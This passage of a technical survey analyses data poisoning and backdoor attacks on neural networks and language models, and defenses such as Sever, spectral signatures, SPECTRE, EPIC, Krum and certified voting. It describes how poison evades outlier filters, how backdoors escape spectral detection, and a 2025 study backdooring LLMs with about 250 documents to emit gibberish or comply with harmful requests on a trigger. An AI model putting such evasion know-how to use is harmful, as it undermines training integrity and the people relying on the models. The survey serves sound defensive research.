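times the largest standard deviation of the clean gradients. At ε = 0.01 this factor is 903, compared with the order of 0.1 for the optimal rate. The bound grows as contamination falls, which probably reflects the proof more than the algorithm's behavior. The analysis also requires ε below 1/12. If 5 percent of the images are poisoned, about one random batch of 128 in 18 exceeds that limit.

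Small errors at each step can add up, because a nonconvex loss lacks the contraction that keeps the total error bounded in the strongly convex theory. Fifty passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128 take about 19,500 steps. With a step size of 0.1, a gradient bias of length 0.1 that always points the same way can move the parameters by a total of about 195. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might achieve its aim without biasing any single step by much.

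### Backdoors at zero cost in clean risk

Even if all these conditions held, a bound on the clean risk would not rule out a backdoor. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show how one can arise in a linear classifier when the clean inputs have no component along some directions of the input space.

For example, let x have two coordinates, with x₂ = 0 on all clean data, and let the correct label be the sign of x₁. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) make identical predictions on clean inputs. If an attacker sets x₂ = 1 as a trigger, the second classifier predicts a positive label whenever x₁ is above −10.

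A gradient filter can easily miss the poison in this example. With logistic loss, each poisoned gradient has length at most 1 along x₂, so poison making up 1 percent of the data adds at most 0.01 to the variance in that direction. If variation along x₁ makes σ = 1, Sever's threshold is 12.

Manoj and Blum define a problem's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data. If the capacity is zero, a backdoor of this kind is impossible. If the classifier has unused directions like x₂, the number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the amount of clean data. An attack that needs 500 examples must poison 1 percent of a training set of 50,000 but only 0.0005 percent of a set of 100 million. The error term σ√ε shrinks with this fraction, but the backdoor still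 works.

Limiting a classifier's capacity can help detect poisoned data. Suppose the clean classes are separated by a margin γ and the trigger changes an input by at most γ. Manoj and Blum prove that a linear classifier whose weight vector has norm at most 1/γ cannot fit enough clean and poisoned examples with the required margin, so the failure to fit reveals the contamination. Ordinary training places no comparable limit on ResNet-18.

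### A lower bound for large models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental, because no method can make large models both highly accurate and secure when their training data come from very different users. Their main result on poisoning concerns N users, each of whom supplies one vector of length at most Δ. If f of them are malicious, no estimator can guarantee an error below about

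fΔ/(N − f)

for the mean of the honest vectors.

The proof compares two cases that produce the same data, as the earlier argument about replacing rare values with zeros did. Let N − f vectors equal −Δu and f vectors equal Δu, where u has length 1. If the f malicious users are those at Δu, the honest mean is −Δu. If they are instead f of the users at −Δu, the honest mean is 2fΔ/(N − f) away from −Δu. Since the estimate is the same in both cases, its error is at least half that distance in one of them.

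For a model with a trillion parameters, El-Mhamdi and colleagues take Δ to be about √d, or one million. If one user in 1000 is malicious, the unavoidable error is then about 1000.

The number of parameters affects this calculation only through the assumed value of Δ. In the second case of the proof, the honest vectors have a standard deviation of about 2Δ√ε along u, or 63,000 here, and the error of 1000 is about half of σ√ε. The theorem therefore gives the same unavoidable error as before, for data in which one honest user in 1000 sends a vector of length Δ in the opposite direction to the rest. If vectors of length one million pointed in unrelated directions, their standard deviation in each direction would be about 1, and σ√ε would be 0.03.

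The dispute is thus mainly about how much honest users differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be secure when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. They consider these conditions unrealistic for language, where users complete the same sentence in different ways and hold conflicting opinions. Their argument that learning is at least as hard as estimating a mean applies to learning in general, since estimating a mean is itself a simple learning problem. It therefore gives no lower bound for a particular network and data set.

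An attacker who supplies examples may also be unable to produce the gradients the worst case requires. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) observe in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that a CIFAR-10 image has 3072 numbers, far fewer than the network has parameters. But their experiments show that poisoning can still do harm despite this restriction.

### Filtering in fewer dimensions

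The uneven spectrum could ease the sample-size problem. In the optimal rate that Cherapanamjeri and Lee use, the number of examples needed is of order Tr Σ/(‖Σ‖ε), so the effective rank, Tr Σ/‖Σ‖, replaces d. If the eigenvalues of ResNet-18's gradient covariance had the proportions reported for the ResNet-50 Hessian, and every eigenvalue in the bulk equaled the median, the effective rank would be below 200. At ε = 0.01, fewer than 20,000 examples would then be enough, ignoring constants.

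This makes the required sample size realistic for gradients at one fixed w, but a proof for training would have to cover all the weights that training might reach. The error √(‖Σ‖ε) still depends on the largest variance, so the few high-variance directions that reduce the required sample size also allow outliers to cause larger errors in all the other directions.

Nicolas and colleagues found that removing the gradient's component in the high-variance directions did not slow training and slightly improved accuracy. A defender might therefore remove these directions and filter the rest with a much smaller σ. But Nicolas and colleagues tested gradient compression, not poisoning, and an attacker could influence which directions the defender removes.

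Other methods reduce the number of coordinates directly. The table compares them for 50,000 images and ε = 0.01, without using the effective rank.

| Gradients that the filter examines | Numbers per image | Memory | Examples, order d/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ResNet-18 | 11 million | 2.2 TB | 1.1 billion |
| Random projection | 1600 | 0.3 GB | 1.1 billion |
| Last layer only | 5130 | 1 GB | 513,000 |

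Random projection saves memory and time but does not reduce the number of samples required, because the final average still has 11 million coordinates. Filtering only the last layer's gradients reduces all three. However, if training continues to change the earlier layers, poisoned samples can affect the model through them, and the filter does not bound that effect.

Fine-tuning only a few parameters reduces d for the training itself. The LoRA method, which Zhao and colleagues used in their main tests, freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix and rank 4, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At ε = 0.01, d/ε is still 3.3 million examples for each such matrix. The loss remains nonconvex because the two thin matrices multiply each other, so Sever's theorem again guarantees at most an approximate critical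 point.

The theory applies most fully when every layer except the last is frozen. With fixed features, the last layer is a form of logistic regression, so the risk is convex. The results for corrupt covariates and labels then apply if the features meet the theorems' conditions. If the risk also has positive curvature, the defender regains a bound on the parameters, which limits the effect of any trigger.

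That limit can still be too loose to exclude a backdoor. With two classes and 512 uncorrelated features of variance 1, a typical feature vector has length 22.6. In the most favorable case for logistic regression, the gradients have standard deviation 0.5 and the curvature is 0.25. At ε = 0.01, the parameter error is then of order 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. A trigger that produces a feature vector of typical length in the worst direction can change the score by up to 4.5, enough to raise a predicted probability from 5 to 83 percent.

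The frozen features must also come from clean data, or the attacker may already have built the trigger into them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that enough verified text exists for large language models. They estimate that English Wikipedia has about four billion words, while a billion people writing 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ in a decade. Pretraining on unverified text brings back the original problem at a larger scale, with every parameter trainable.

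## Backdoors and targeted poisoning in neural networks, 2018 to 2026

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses a filter to look for backdoors, which a bound on the clean risk does not rule out. The filter is nearly the same as the one in Sever, which Li also co-wrote, but it examines learned representations instead of gradients. These are the vectors of activations in one of the network's later layers, and using them reduces the number of dimensions from millions to hundreds or thousands.

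### Spectral signatures

The method first trains a network on the poisoned data. It then takes the images with each label and scores them as Sever does, by their squared projections onto the direction of largest variance. It deletes the 1.5n images with the highest scores, where n is the largest number of poisoned images the user expects, and trains a new network from scratch.

The filter could not detect the trigger in the raw pixels because its signal was too weak. Training should amplify that signal in the later layers, since the trigger alone predicts the attacker's label.

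Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² bound the variance of both the clean and the poisoned representations in every direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the two groups if the distance between their means is at least

σ√(6/ε).

The required distance is 11σ for ε = 0.05 and 24σ for ε = 0.01, so rarer poison has to lie further away before the guarantee applies.

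On CIFAR-10, the attack added 250 or 500 mislabeled images with a small mark to the 5,000 images of one class, about 0.5 or 1 percent of the training set. Without a defense, the networks assigned 74 to 99.9 percent of marked test images to the attacker's class, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 92 percent. A filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main settings. After retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, too few to keep the backdoor working.

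Tran and colleagues also tried several robust optimization methods, citing Sever and robust gradient descent among others. The methods did not reliably detect the poisoned images, but the paper gives no figures.

The method did much worse against the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the poisoned images show no visible trigger. The filter flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, but in most tests none of the flagged images were poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have had unusually low scores.

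### Why whitening helps

The direction of largest variance may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose that the clean representations of a class have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and that 125 poisoned images are added to 5,000 clean ones, at a distance of 5 from the clean mean along the second axis. They raise the variance along that axis to only about 1.6, so the filter still scores images along the first axis, where poisoned and clean images have similar scores.

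Whitening rescales the data so that the clean part has variance 1 in every direction. Here it divides the first coordinate by 10. The second coordinate now has the largest variance, and the poisoned images score about 24 on it, compared with about 1 for a typical clean image.

The rescaling needs the covariance of the clean images alone, because whitening with the covariance of all the images would make the variance exactly 1 along the second axis too, and the poison would no longer stand out there. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with the robust methods of 2017. In one test with 125 poisoned images, its filter removed none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

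The representations have d = 4,096 dimensions, and robust covariance estimation needs about d²/ε² examples, which is billions at ε = 0.05. SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto at most about 100 of their leading directions. Even with 60 directions, the formula gives more than a million images, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments. The right number of directions also depends on the attack. One attack required at most 55 and another at least 85, so SPECTRE tries several numbers and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score after whitening.

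SPECTRE's score is a weighted sum over all directions, with exponentially larger weights for those with more variance. It is a compromise between the squared length of a whitened vector, which works poorly when the poison occupies only a few directions, and the projection onto the top direction, which works poorly when the poison occupies many.

The table gives the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that the retrained network assigned to the attacker's class. The split trigger divides the poisoned images into three groups and uses a different pixel for each, which spreads the signal over several directions.

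| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Three pixels, split | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 0.4 |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral signatures defense made the attack more successful because it deleted clean images, which raised the proportion of poisoned ones. SPECTRE removed the backdoor in every case, and accuracy on clean images was usually between 92.5 and 93.5 percent.

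### Backdoors without a separate cluster

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed attacks to break this assumption by poisoning the data alone. The poison forces the network to combine the trigger with ordinary image features, so the poisoned images no longer form a separate cluster. These attacks evaded defenses of this family while keeping a high success rate and nearly unchanged clean accuracy. Qi and colleagues also found that separation does occur across a diverse set of earlier attacks, so the defenses remain useful against attackers who don't plan for them.

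SPECTRE also gave inconsistent results in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which poisons small synthetic training sets that summarize larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poison on a set of house-number images but not on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy on STL10 never exceeded 50 percent.

*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* considers many clients who train a shared model together. Its defense repeatedly trains a second model from scratch on data from the clients that pass a filter, and stops the training early. In a simplified setting, this second model provably doesn't learn the backdoor when SPECTRE is the filter.

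### Clipping and noise

A defense can also act on the gradients during training. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* observes that poisoned gradients tend to be larger than clean ones and to point in different directions. Its defense uses a method from differential privacy that clips each example's gradient and adds random noise.

Clipping reduced the success rate of a targeted attack with a single poisoned example on a logistic regression model from 47 to 9 percent. On a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the success rate from 50 to 21 percent, but the network lost 48 percent of its clean accuracy. Combining clipping with noise was about as effective, with a 15 percent loss of clean accuracy.

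The defense was much weaker when the attacker could add several poisoned examples. If five of them have similar gradients and land in the same batch, clipping each gradient at c still lets them contribute up to 5c. In the logistic regression tests, clipping alone left the attack's success rate above 94 percent, though the average number of poisoned examples needed for success rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding enough noise cut the success rate to 7 percent but also reduced the model's accuracy by 75 percent. The noise stays the same size throughout training while the gradients of clean examples shrink, so it eventually obscures them.

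These tests used more poison but did not adapt it to the defense. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) cites a 2020 result by Veldanda and Garg that an attacker can adapt to such methods by accounting for the altered gradients when making the poison.

### Poison that imitates a useful gradient

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, undermined the premise that harmful gradients stand out. Their attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular image x_t as class y′. Training on that image with the wrong label would work, but a person checking the data would notice. The attacker instead makes slight changes to P correctly labeled images z₁, …, z_P so that, up to length,

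∇ℓ(w; (x_t, y′)) ≈ (1/P) Σ ∇ℓ(w; zᵢ).

Ordinary training on these images then also lowers the loss on the mislabeled target. Only the average of the images' gradients has to align with the gradient of that loss, and no single gradient needs to be unusual.

Suppose 1 percent of the examples are poisoned, the clean gradients have mean 0 and variance 1 along the target's direction, and each poisoned gradient has a component of 1 in that direction. The poisoned examples have ordinary outlier scores and leave the variance at about 1. They shift the average gradient by 0.01, a tenth of the error σ√ε that robust mean estimation tolerates. But the shift has the same direction at every step, and the clean gradients may do little to counteract it because the clean data do not include the target image.

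Geiping and colleagues could make a 34-layer network misclassify a chosen image by changing 0.1 percent of ImageNet, a large photo dataset. The attacker knew the type of network but not its starting weights or the order of the data. Strong differential privacy was the only defense they considered that helped, and it gave only partial protection.

### Dropping isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues found that most of the altered images in this attack fail to imitate the target. When a network was trained from scratch, about 8 percent of 500 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed. The gradients of these effective images move away from those of their own class early in training, and they also differ from one another because each image starts from a different photograph.

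Their defense, EPIC, therefore looks for gradients with no close neighbors. It uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which takes little extra computation. After a warm-up period, it repeats these steps every few passes over the data:

1. In each class, choose a set of representative examples, 10 to 30 percent of the data, whose gradients lie close to those of the rest.
2. Assign every example to the representative with the nearest gradient.
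3. Delete each representative to which no other example belongs.

A spectral filter detects poisoned examples when they deviate in a common direction, whereas EPIC detects them when they are isolated.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 1 percent poison and 100 target images. No color value in a poisoned image changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

| Defense | Targets misclassified | Clean accuracy | Training time |
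|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 3 h 22 min |
| Clipping and noise | 2% | 80.7% | 1 h 23 min |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 30% representatives | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1 h 28 min |

EPIC gives the best combination of protection and accuracy here, although its strictest setting lowers accuracy by about eight points. Against a backdoor attack that also matches gradients, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 79 to 12 percent.

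Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defense, but they didn't test EPIC against poison designed to evade it. They acknowledge that effective poison in clusters would escape EPIC. They expect such poison to take a lot of computation to make, but leave one way of making it to future work. Their theorem shows that the training loss falls much as it would on the full data set, which includes the poison, so it doesn't establish whether EPIC would stop such an attacker.

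### When a backdoor leaves no visible curvature

The February 2026 analysis by Granziol also shows when a backdoor escapes spectral detection altogether. As described earlier, poison at distance r from the triggered input adds input curvature of (r²/ℓ⁴)Δ² if it changes the output by Δ. For m nearly identical poisoned examples, this change is about

Δ = e^(−r²/2ℓ²)·m/(c + m),

where ℓ is again the range of the kernel and c is the strength of regularization. The added curvature is visible only if it exceeds the curvature B that clean data produce.

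For ℓ = 1, c = 10 and B = 0.01, a backdoor at a distance of r = 0.2 becomes visible once Δ exceeds 0.5, which takes 11 copies. At r = 0.05, Δ would have to exceed 2, but it can never exceed 1, so no number of copies makes the backdoor visible. In a linear model the curvature doesn't vanish in this way, so the backdoor can't stay hidden like this.

Granziol fitted a linear model to the MNIST handwritten digits with 10 percent of the data poisoned. A formula for the change in weights matched the retrained model almost exactly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 110-layer residual networks learned the backdoor at poison rates too low for the trigger to appear in the top eigenvector of the curvature matrix. At higher rates, the trigger sometimes moved to a lower-ranked eigenvector, so an inspector who checked only the top one would miss it.

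Spectral signatures and SPECTRE do not examine input curvature, so Granziol's measurements of CIFAR-10 features are more directly relevant to them. With 1 percent poison, the average triggered image of another class lay about 1.4 from the center of the attacker's class, whose clean images had a total spread of 2.2. The lemma of Tran and colleagues requires a distance of about eight standard deviations at this poison rate. The measured distance would meet that requirement only if the clean spread were divided fairly evenly among at least 160 directions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter might still succeed when it is not met.

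The proposed remedy adds the penalty (κ/2)E‖∇ₓℓ‖² to the loss, where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The penalty makes the output less sensitive to small input changes such as a trigger, but makes the training data harder to fit. It worked best when combined with random cropping and flipping of the images.

| Penalty κ | Passes over the data | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
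|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

These figures are for 2 percent poisoning. Granziol concludes that the combination produces networks immune to poisoning, but the last row contradicts this, because longer training restored most of the backdoor along with four points of accuracy.

### A fixed number of documents

Language models train on so much text that an attacker would struggle to supply even 0.1 percent of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs far less. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger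 phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 100 documents were not enough. In further tests on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the backdoor switched the output from English to German. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples seen, at poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

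A bound in terms of ε describes this threat badly. In the table, ε is the poisoned share of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 250 |
| ε | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Error term σ√ε | 0.0059σ | 0.0013σ |
| Separation in the lemma, σ√(6/ε) | 410σ | 1,900σ |

The guaranteed error falls while the backdoor works as well as before, as with the linear classifiers of Manoj and Blum. The separation needed for guaranteed detection grows almost fivefold. Searching images one class at a time raises the poisoned share of the data being searched about tenfold, but ordinary web text has no class labels, so it cannot be divided this way.

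Filtering each batch doesn't solve the problem. If one example in a batch of 500 is poisoned, its gradient must lie about 74σ from the others along some direction to trigger Sever's filter, which has a threshold of 12σ². At smaller distances, it shifts the batch average by at most about 0.15σ, a small error under the theory. The attack needs at most 250 such batches. Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into each batch made them less effective, and suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data.

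A filter that evaluates each example separately, such as GradSentry, depends less on ε, though its main tests used 10 percent poison. On the question-answering data mentioned earlier, it wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the clean examples. If the 13-billion-parameter model's training text consists of documents of 1,000 tokens each, the same rate would flag 23 million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. A developer could perhaps accept deleting all the flagged documents, but could not check them by hand. Finding them would also require computing a gradient for each of the 260 million documents.

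## Poisoning that degrades a whole neural network, 2017 to 2026

The theorems on robust gradients bound the loss on clean data, which is what an availability attack tries to raise. For linear models, one can also bound the damage without assuming anything about the clean gradients. In 2017 Steinhardt, Koh and Liang did this for a defender who sanitizes the data, deleting every example outside some permitted region, and then trains on the rest. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data is at most the total training loss, which training makes as small as possible. If the region contains all the clean data, their loss after training is therefore at most

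max over D′ of min over w of [L(w; D) + L(w; D′)],

where D is the clean data, D′ is any permitted set of poison, and L adds up the loss over a data set. For convex losses a program can compute this bound, and the same computation produces an attack.

The bound depends on how well the sanitizer works. In 2018 Koh, Steinhardt and Liang defeated common sanitizers with poison that stays within the sanitizers' limits (the journal version appeared in 2022). One of their attacks chooses harmful parameters in advance and looks for poison that has a low loss at those parameters. The poison then also has a low loss under the model the defender trains, so deleting the examples with the largest losses misses it. They also showed that two distinct poisoned examples, repeated many times, are often enough. The copies lie close together, so a search for isolated points misses them too. The spam attacks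 in the Sever experiments came from this work.

### Poisoning a network once

These attacks work poorly on neural networks. The harmful parameters usually came from training on many flipped labels, which networks tolerate well. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added as many mislabeled MNIST images as there were clean ones, and two networks lost only about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. An attack based on the min-max formula raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 99.13 to 99.55 percent. The formula assumes that poison which raises the training loss also harms the model on new data, but this is not necessarily true of a network.

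Lu and colleagues instead chose the poison by its effect on held-out data after retraining, altering only the images and keeping the labels correct. On MNIST, they added 1,260 poisoned images to 42,000 clean ones, or 3 percent. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a small fully connected network and 1.11 for a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the same percentage of poison lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, from 94.95 percent.

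The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the type of model. Poison made for logistic regression or the fully connected network did little harm to other models, but poison made for the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of all three by 1.1 to 3.2 points. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can therefore still do some damage.

### Which parameters an attacker can reach

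The follow-up paper, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asks which parameters w an attacker can force a model to learn. Training can stop only where the gradients average to zero, so the poison has to cancel the clean gradient at w:

g_clean(w) + r·g_poison(w) = 0,

where g_clean and g_poison are average gradients and r is the number of poisoned examples per clean one.

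In linear regression a single example can have any gradient, so every w is reachable with any r above zero. In logistic regression, the product of w with one example's gradient is never below about −0.28. The attacker therefore needs

r ≥ w·g_clean(w)/0.28.

In the earlier example, 73 of the 100 examples with x = 1 had label 1, which gave a slope of 0.99. The attacker needs at least 166 poisoned examples to change the slope to −1, but only one to change it to −0.004. Both slopes make the model predict the less common label, so this threshold limits how confident the model can be in its wrong predictions, but not how often it is wrong.

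Poisoning can also harm a network with far less poison than it needs to reach a target set of weights. Lu and colleagues made their target weights by corrupting them directly, without any poisoned data. For ResNet-18, the corrupted weights lowered accuracy by 21.69 points, and the estimated threshold for reaching them was 1.29 poisoned images per clean one. The threshold they prove for ten classes is about four times lower. Yet an attack with only 3 percent poison, far below either threshold, lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, nearly two thirds as much as the corrupted weights did and more than twice as much as the 2022 attack.

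### Sever against these attacks

Both papers tested Sever on MNIST. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 3 percent poisoned data. In the last two columns, the attacker keeps the pixel values within the range of the clean images.

| Model | 2022 attack | with Sever | 2023 attack | with Sever | 2023 attack, clipped | with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.13 | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
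| Fully connected network | 1.50 | 1.32 | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

Sever undid 42 to 47 percent of the damage from the unclipped attack, but only 14 to 30 percent when the pixels stayed in range. In 2022, Lu and colleagues wrote that Sever significantly reduced their attack's effectiveness, although it undid only 12 to 24 percent of the damage. Sever was the best of the four defenses they tested. Deleting the images with the largest losses recovered at most 0.23 points.

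At r = 0.03, the poisoned gradients must average 33 times the length of the clean gradient they cancel, but Sever can detect them only if that length exceeds the natural scatter of the gradients. With more poison, each poisoned gradient can be smaller. At r = 0.1, logistic regression lost 63.83 points without Sever and 59.79 with it.

These tests don't contradict Sever's theorem. In both papers Sever deleted only as many images as the attacker had added, so every clean image it deleted left a poisoned one in the data. The version in the theorem keeps deleting images until the variance is low, and its proof covers at most about 3 percent contamination. Neither attack took Sever's outlier score into account, so an attacker who designed the poison to keep that score low could probably preserve more of the damage.

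### When the attacker sends gradients

A separate line of research concerns distributed training with Byzantine workers, which can send the central machine any gradient. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a robust replacement for the average. Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbors and keeps the gradient with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring gradients. When set to tolerate 10 Byzantine gradients out of 100, Multi-Krum uses 88 neighbors for each score and averages the 88 lowest-scoring gradients.

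In 2019 Baruch and colleagues found an attack that keeps malicious gradients within the normal variation of honest ones. The malicious workers all send the average honest gradient, shifted in every coordinate by a modest multiple of the standard deviation. With 1.6 million coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, an honest gradient is about 1,265 from the mean, while a malicious gradient shifted by half a standard deviation in every coordinate is only 632 away. Krum is therefore more likely to select a malicious gradient. If malicious gradients make up 1 percent of the total, they shift the plain average by 6.3.

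Norm pruning has the same weakness, because it also ignores whether the deviations share a direction. A spectral filter considers direction, but it needs enough gradients. The shifted gradients add a variance of about 4,000 along their common direction. In a batch of 256, honest gradients alone produce a variance of about 6,250 in hundreds of directions, because each gradient points a different way. The filter would therefore not detect the shifted gradients.

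An attacker who can only supply data has less freedom than one who can submit gradients directly, except in simple models. In linear regression, the example x = g, y = w·g − 1 has gradient g, so poisoned data can imitate any malicious gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that data poisoning and gradient attacks are equivalent for convex losses. It remained unclear whether data poisoning could do as much damage to neural networks as gradient attacks.

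### Poison recomputed at every step

Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, mainly with a convolutional network of 1.6 million parameters. Their attacker knows the current weights, the optimizer and the rule for combining gradients. The attacker cannot see the clean batch but can estimate its gradients from similar images. At every step, the attacker chooses a malicious gradient and searches for images whose gradient is close to it. This is gradient inversion, which others had developed to reconstruct private training data from gradients. In a privacy attack, a solution always exists because real data produced the gradient, but an arbitrary malicious gradient may correspond to no image.

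The table shows results for the attack by Baruch and colleagues, both with gradients sent directly and with images that imitate those gradients. Adam is a common optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Chance accuracy is 10 percent.

| Optimizer and aggregator | Malicious gradients | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent, average | chance level at 1% contamination | three of four runs diverged at 1% |
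| Adam, average | chance level at 1% | best accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3% at 1% and to 62.1% at 20% |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent, Multi-Krum with 10% tolerance | best accuracy 41.7% at 1%, 15.0% at 5% | large losses at 5% |

Poisoned images can thus do as much damage as malicious gradients, but less reliably. Under Adam they only slowed training, so that with 20 percent poison the network took 22 passes over the data to reach its best accuracy instead of four. Adam gave no such protection against malicious gradients sent directly, so part of the difficulty must be finding images that produce gradients close enough to the malicious ones. An availability attack did succeed against a small vision transformer trained with Adam, but only at higher levels of contamination.

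Bouaziz and colleagues tested only one robust aggregator, Multi-Krum, and no spectral filter. When the attacker simply tried to reverse the direction of training, Multi-Krum rejected nearly all the poisoned images at up to 10 percent contamination. But it accepted more than 90 percent of those that imitated the attack of Baruch and colleagues. The attack did not always succeed when the images were accepted, and Multi-Krum made the network more robust overall, though it slightly reduced its accuracy.

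### How realistic the attacker is

Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting impractical for now. Someone who posts images on the web cannot see a model's weights at every step or add new images to each batch. A participant in distributed training may see the weights, but can often send malicious gradients directly instead of images. The attack is best suited to a system that shares its current weights, accepts data but not gradients, and trains on new contributions almost immediately.

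The experiment is more useful as a test of the theory. Several theorems on data streams allow the adversary to react to the current parameters, as this attacker does. Real images can produce only a small part of all possible gradients, but the diverging runs show that this restriction alone does not protect networks.

These tests are weaker evidence that poisoning 1 percent of the data can ruin networks in general. The result at that level comes from four runs of one small network, using the most effective attack and training without Adam. The attack worked less well when the poisoned images had to resemble real ones. Monitoring accuracy on held-out images and stopping training early also limited the damage. For an attacker who poisons the data only once, the 13.73-point drop in accuracy that Lu and colleagues caused in ResNet-18 is a better guide to the likely damage.

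### Voting among separately trained models

Some guarantees require no assumptions about clean gradients. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into k parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A hash of each example alone determines its part, so a poisoned example can change only one classifier's vote. If 12 of 16 classifiers vote for one class and three for the runner-up, four poisoned examples can narrow the vote to 8 against 7 but cannot change the outcome. Even a unanimous vote can withstand at most k/2 poisoned examples.

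A larger k therefore protects against more poison but leaves each classifier with less data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small images in 1000 classes. A single model classified 52.53 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 35.92 percent for three voting models and 18.29 percent for 16. With 16 models, the guarantee covers at most eight poisoned images, or 0.0006 percent of the data.

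Computation was less of a problem than accuracy. Wang and Feizi made the 16 networks narrower and trained all of them in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. However, the 16 networks took almost six times as long as the single model to classify the test images.

Voting works better on easy problems such as MNIST. With 3000 classifiers, each trained on 20 images or fewer, Lu and colleagues could certify about 49 percent of the test images for logistic regression when the poison amounted to 0.8 percent of the data. But for the convolutional network, voting lowered accuracy more than the 2023 attack did. The attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 99.13 to 96.36 percent, while the voting system reached only 93.15 percent before any attack. The undefended network, however, has no guarantee against a stronger attack.

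### Certified bounds on ordinary training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead bound what poison can do to a single model under ordinary training. Alongside each parameter, their algorithm keeps an interval that contains every value the parameter could have reached if an attacker had poisoned up to n examples in each batch. At each step it does the following:

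1. Bound each example's gradient over all parameter values in the current intervals.
2. Find the largest and smallest average gradient that n poisoned examples could produce.
3. Move both ends of each interval accordingly.

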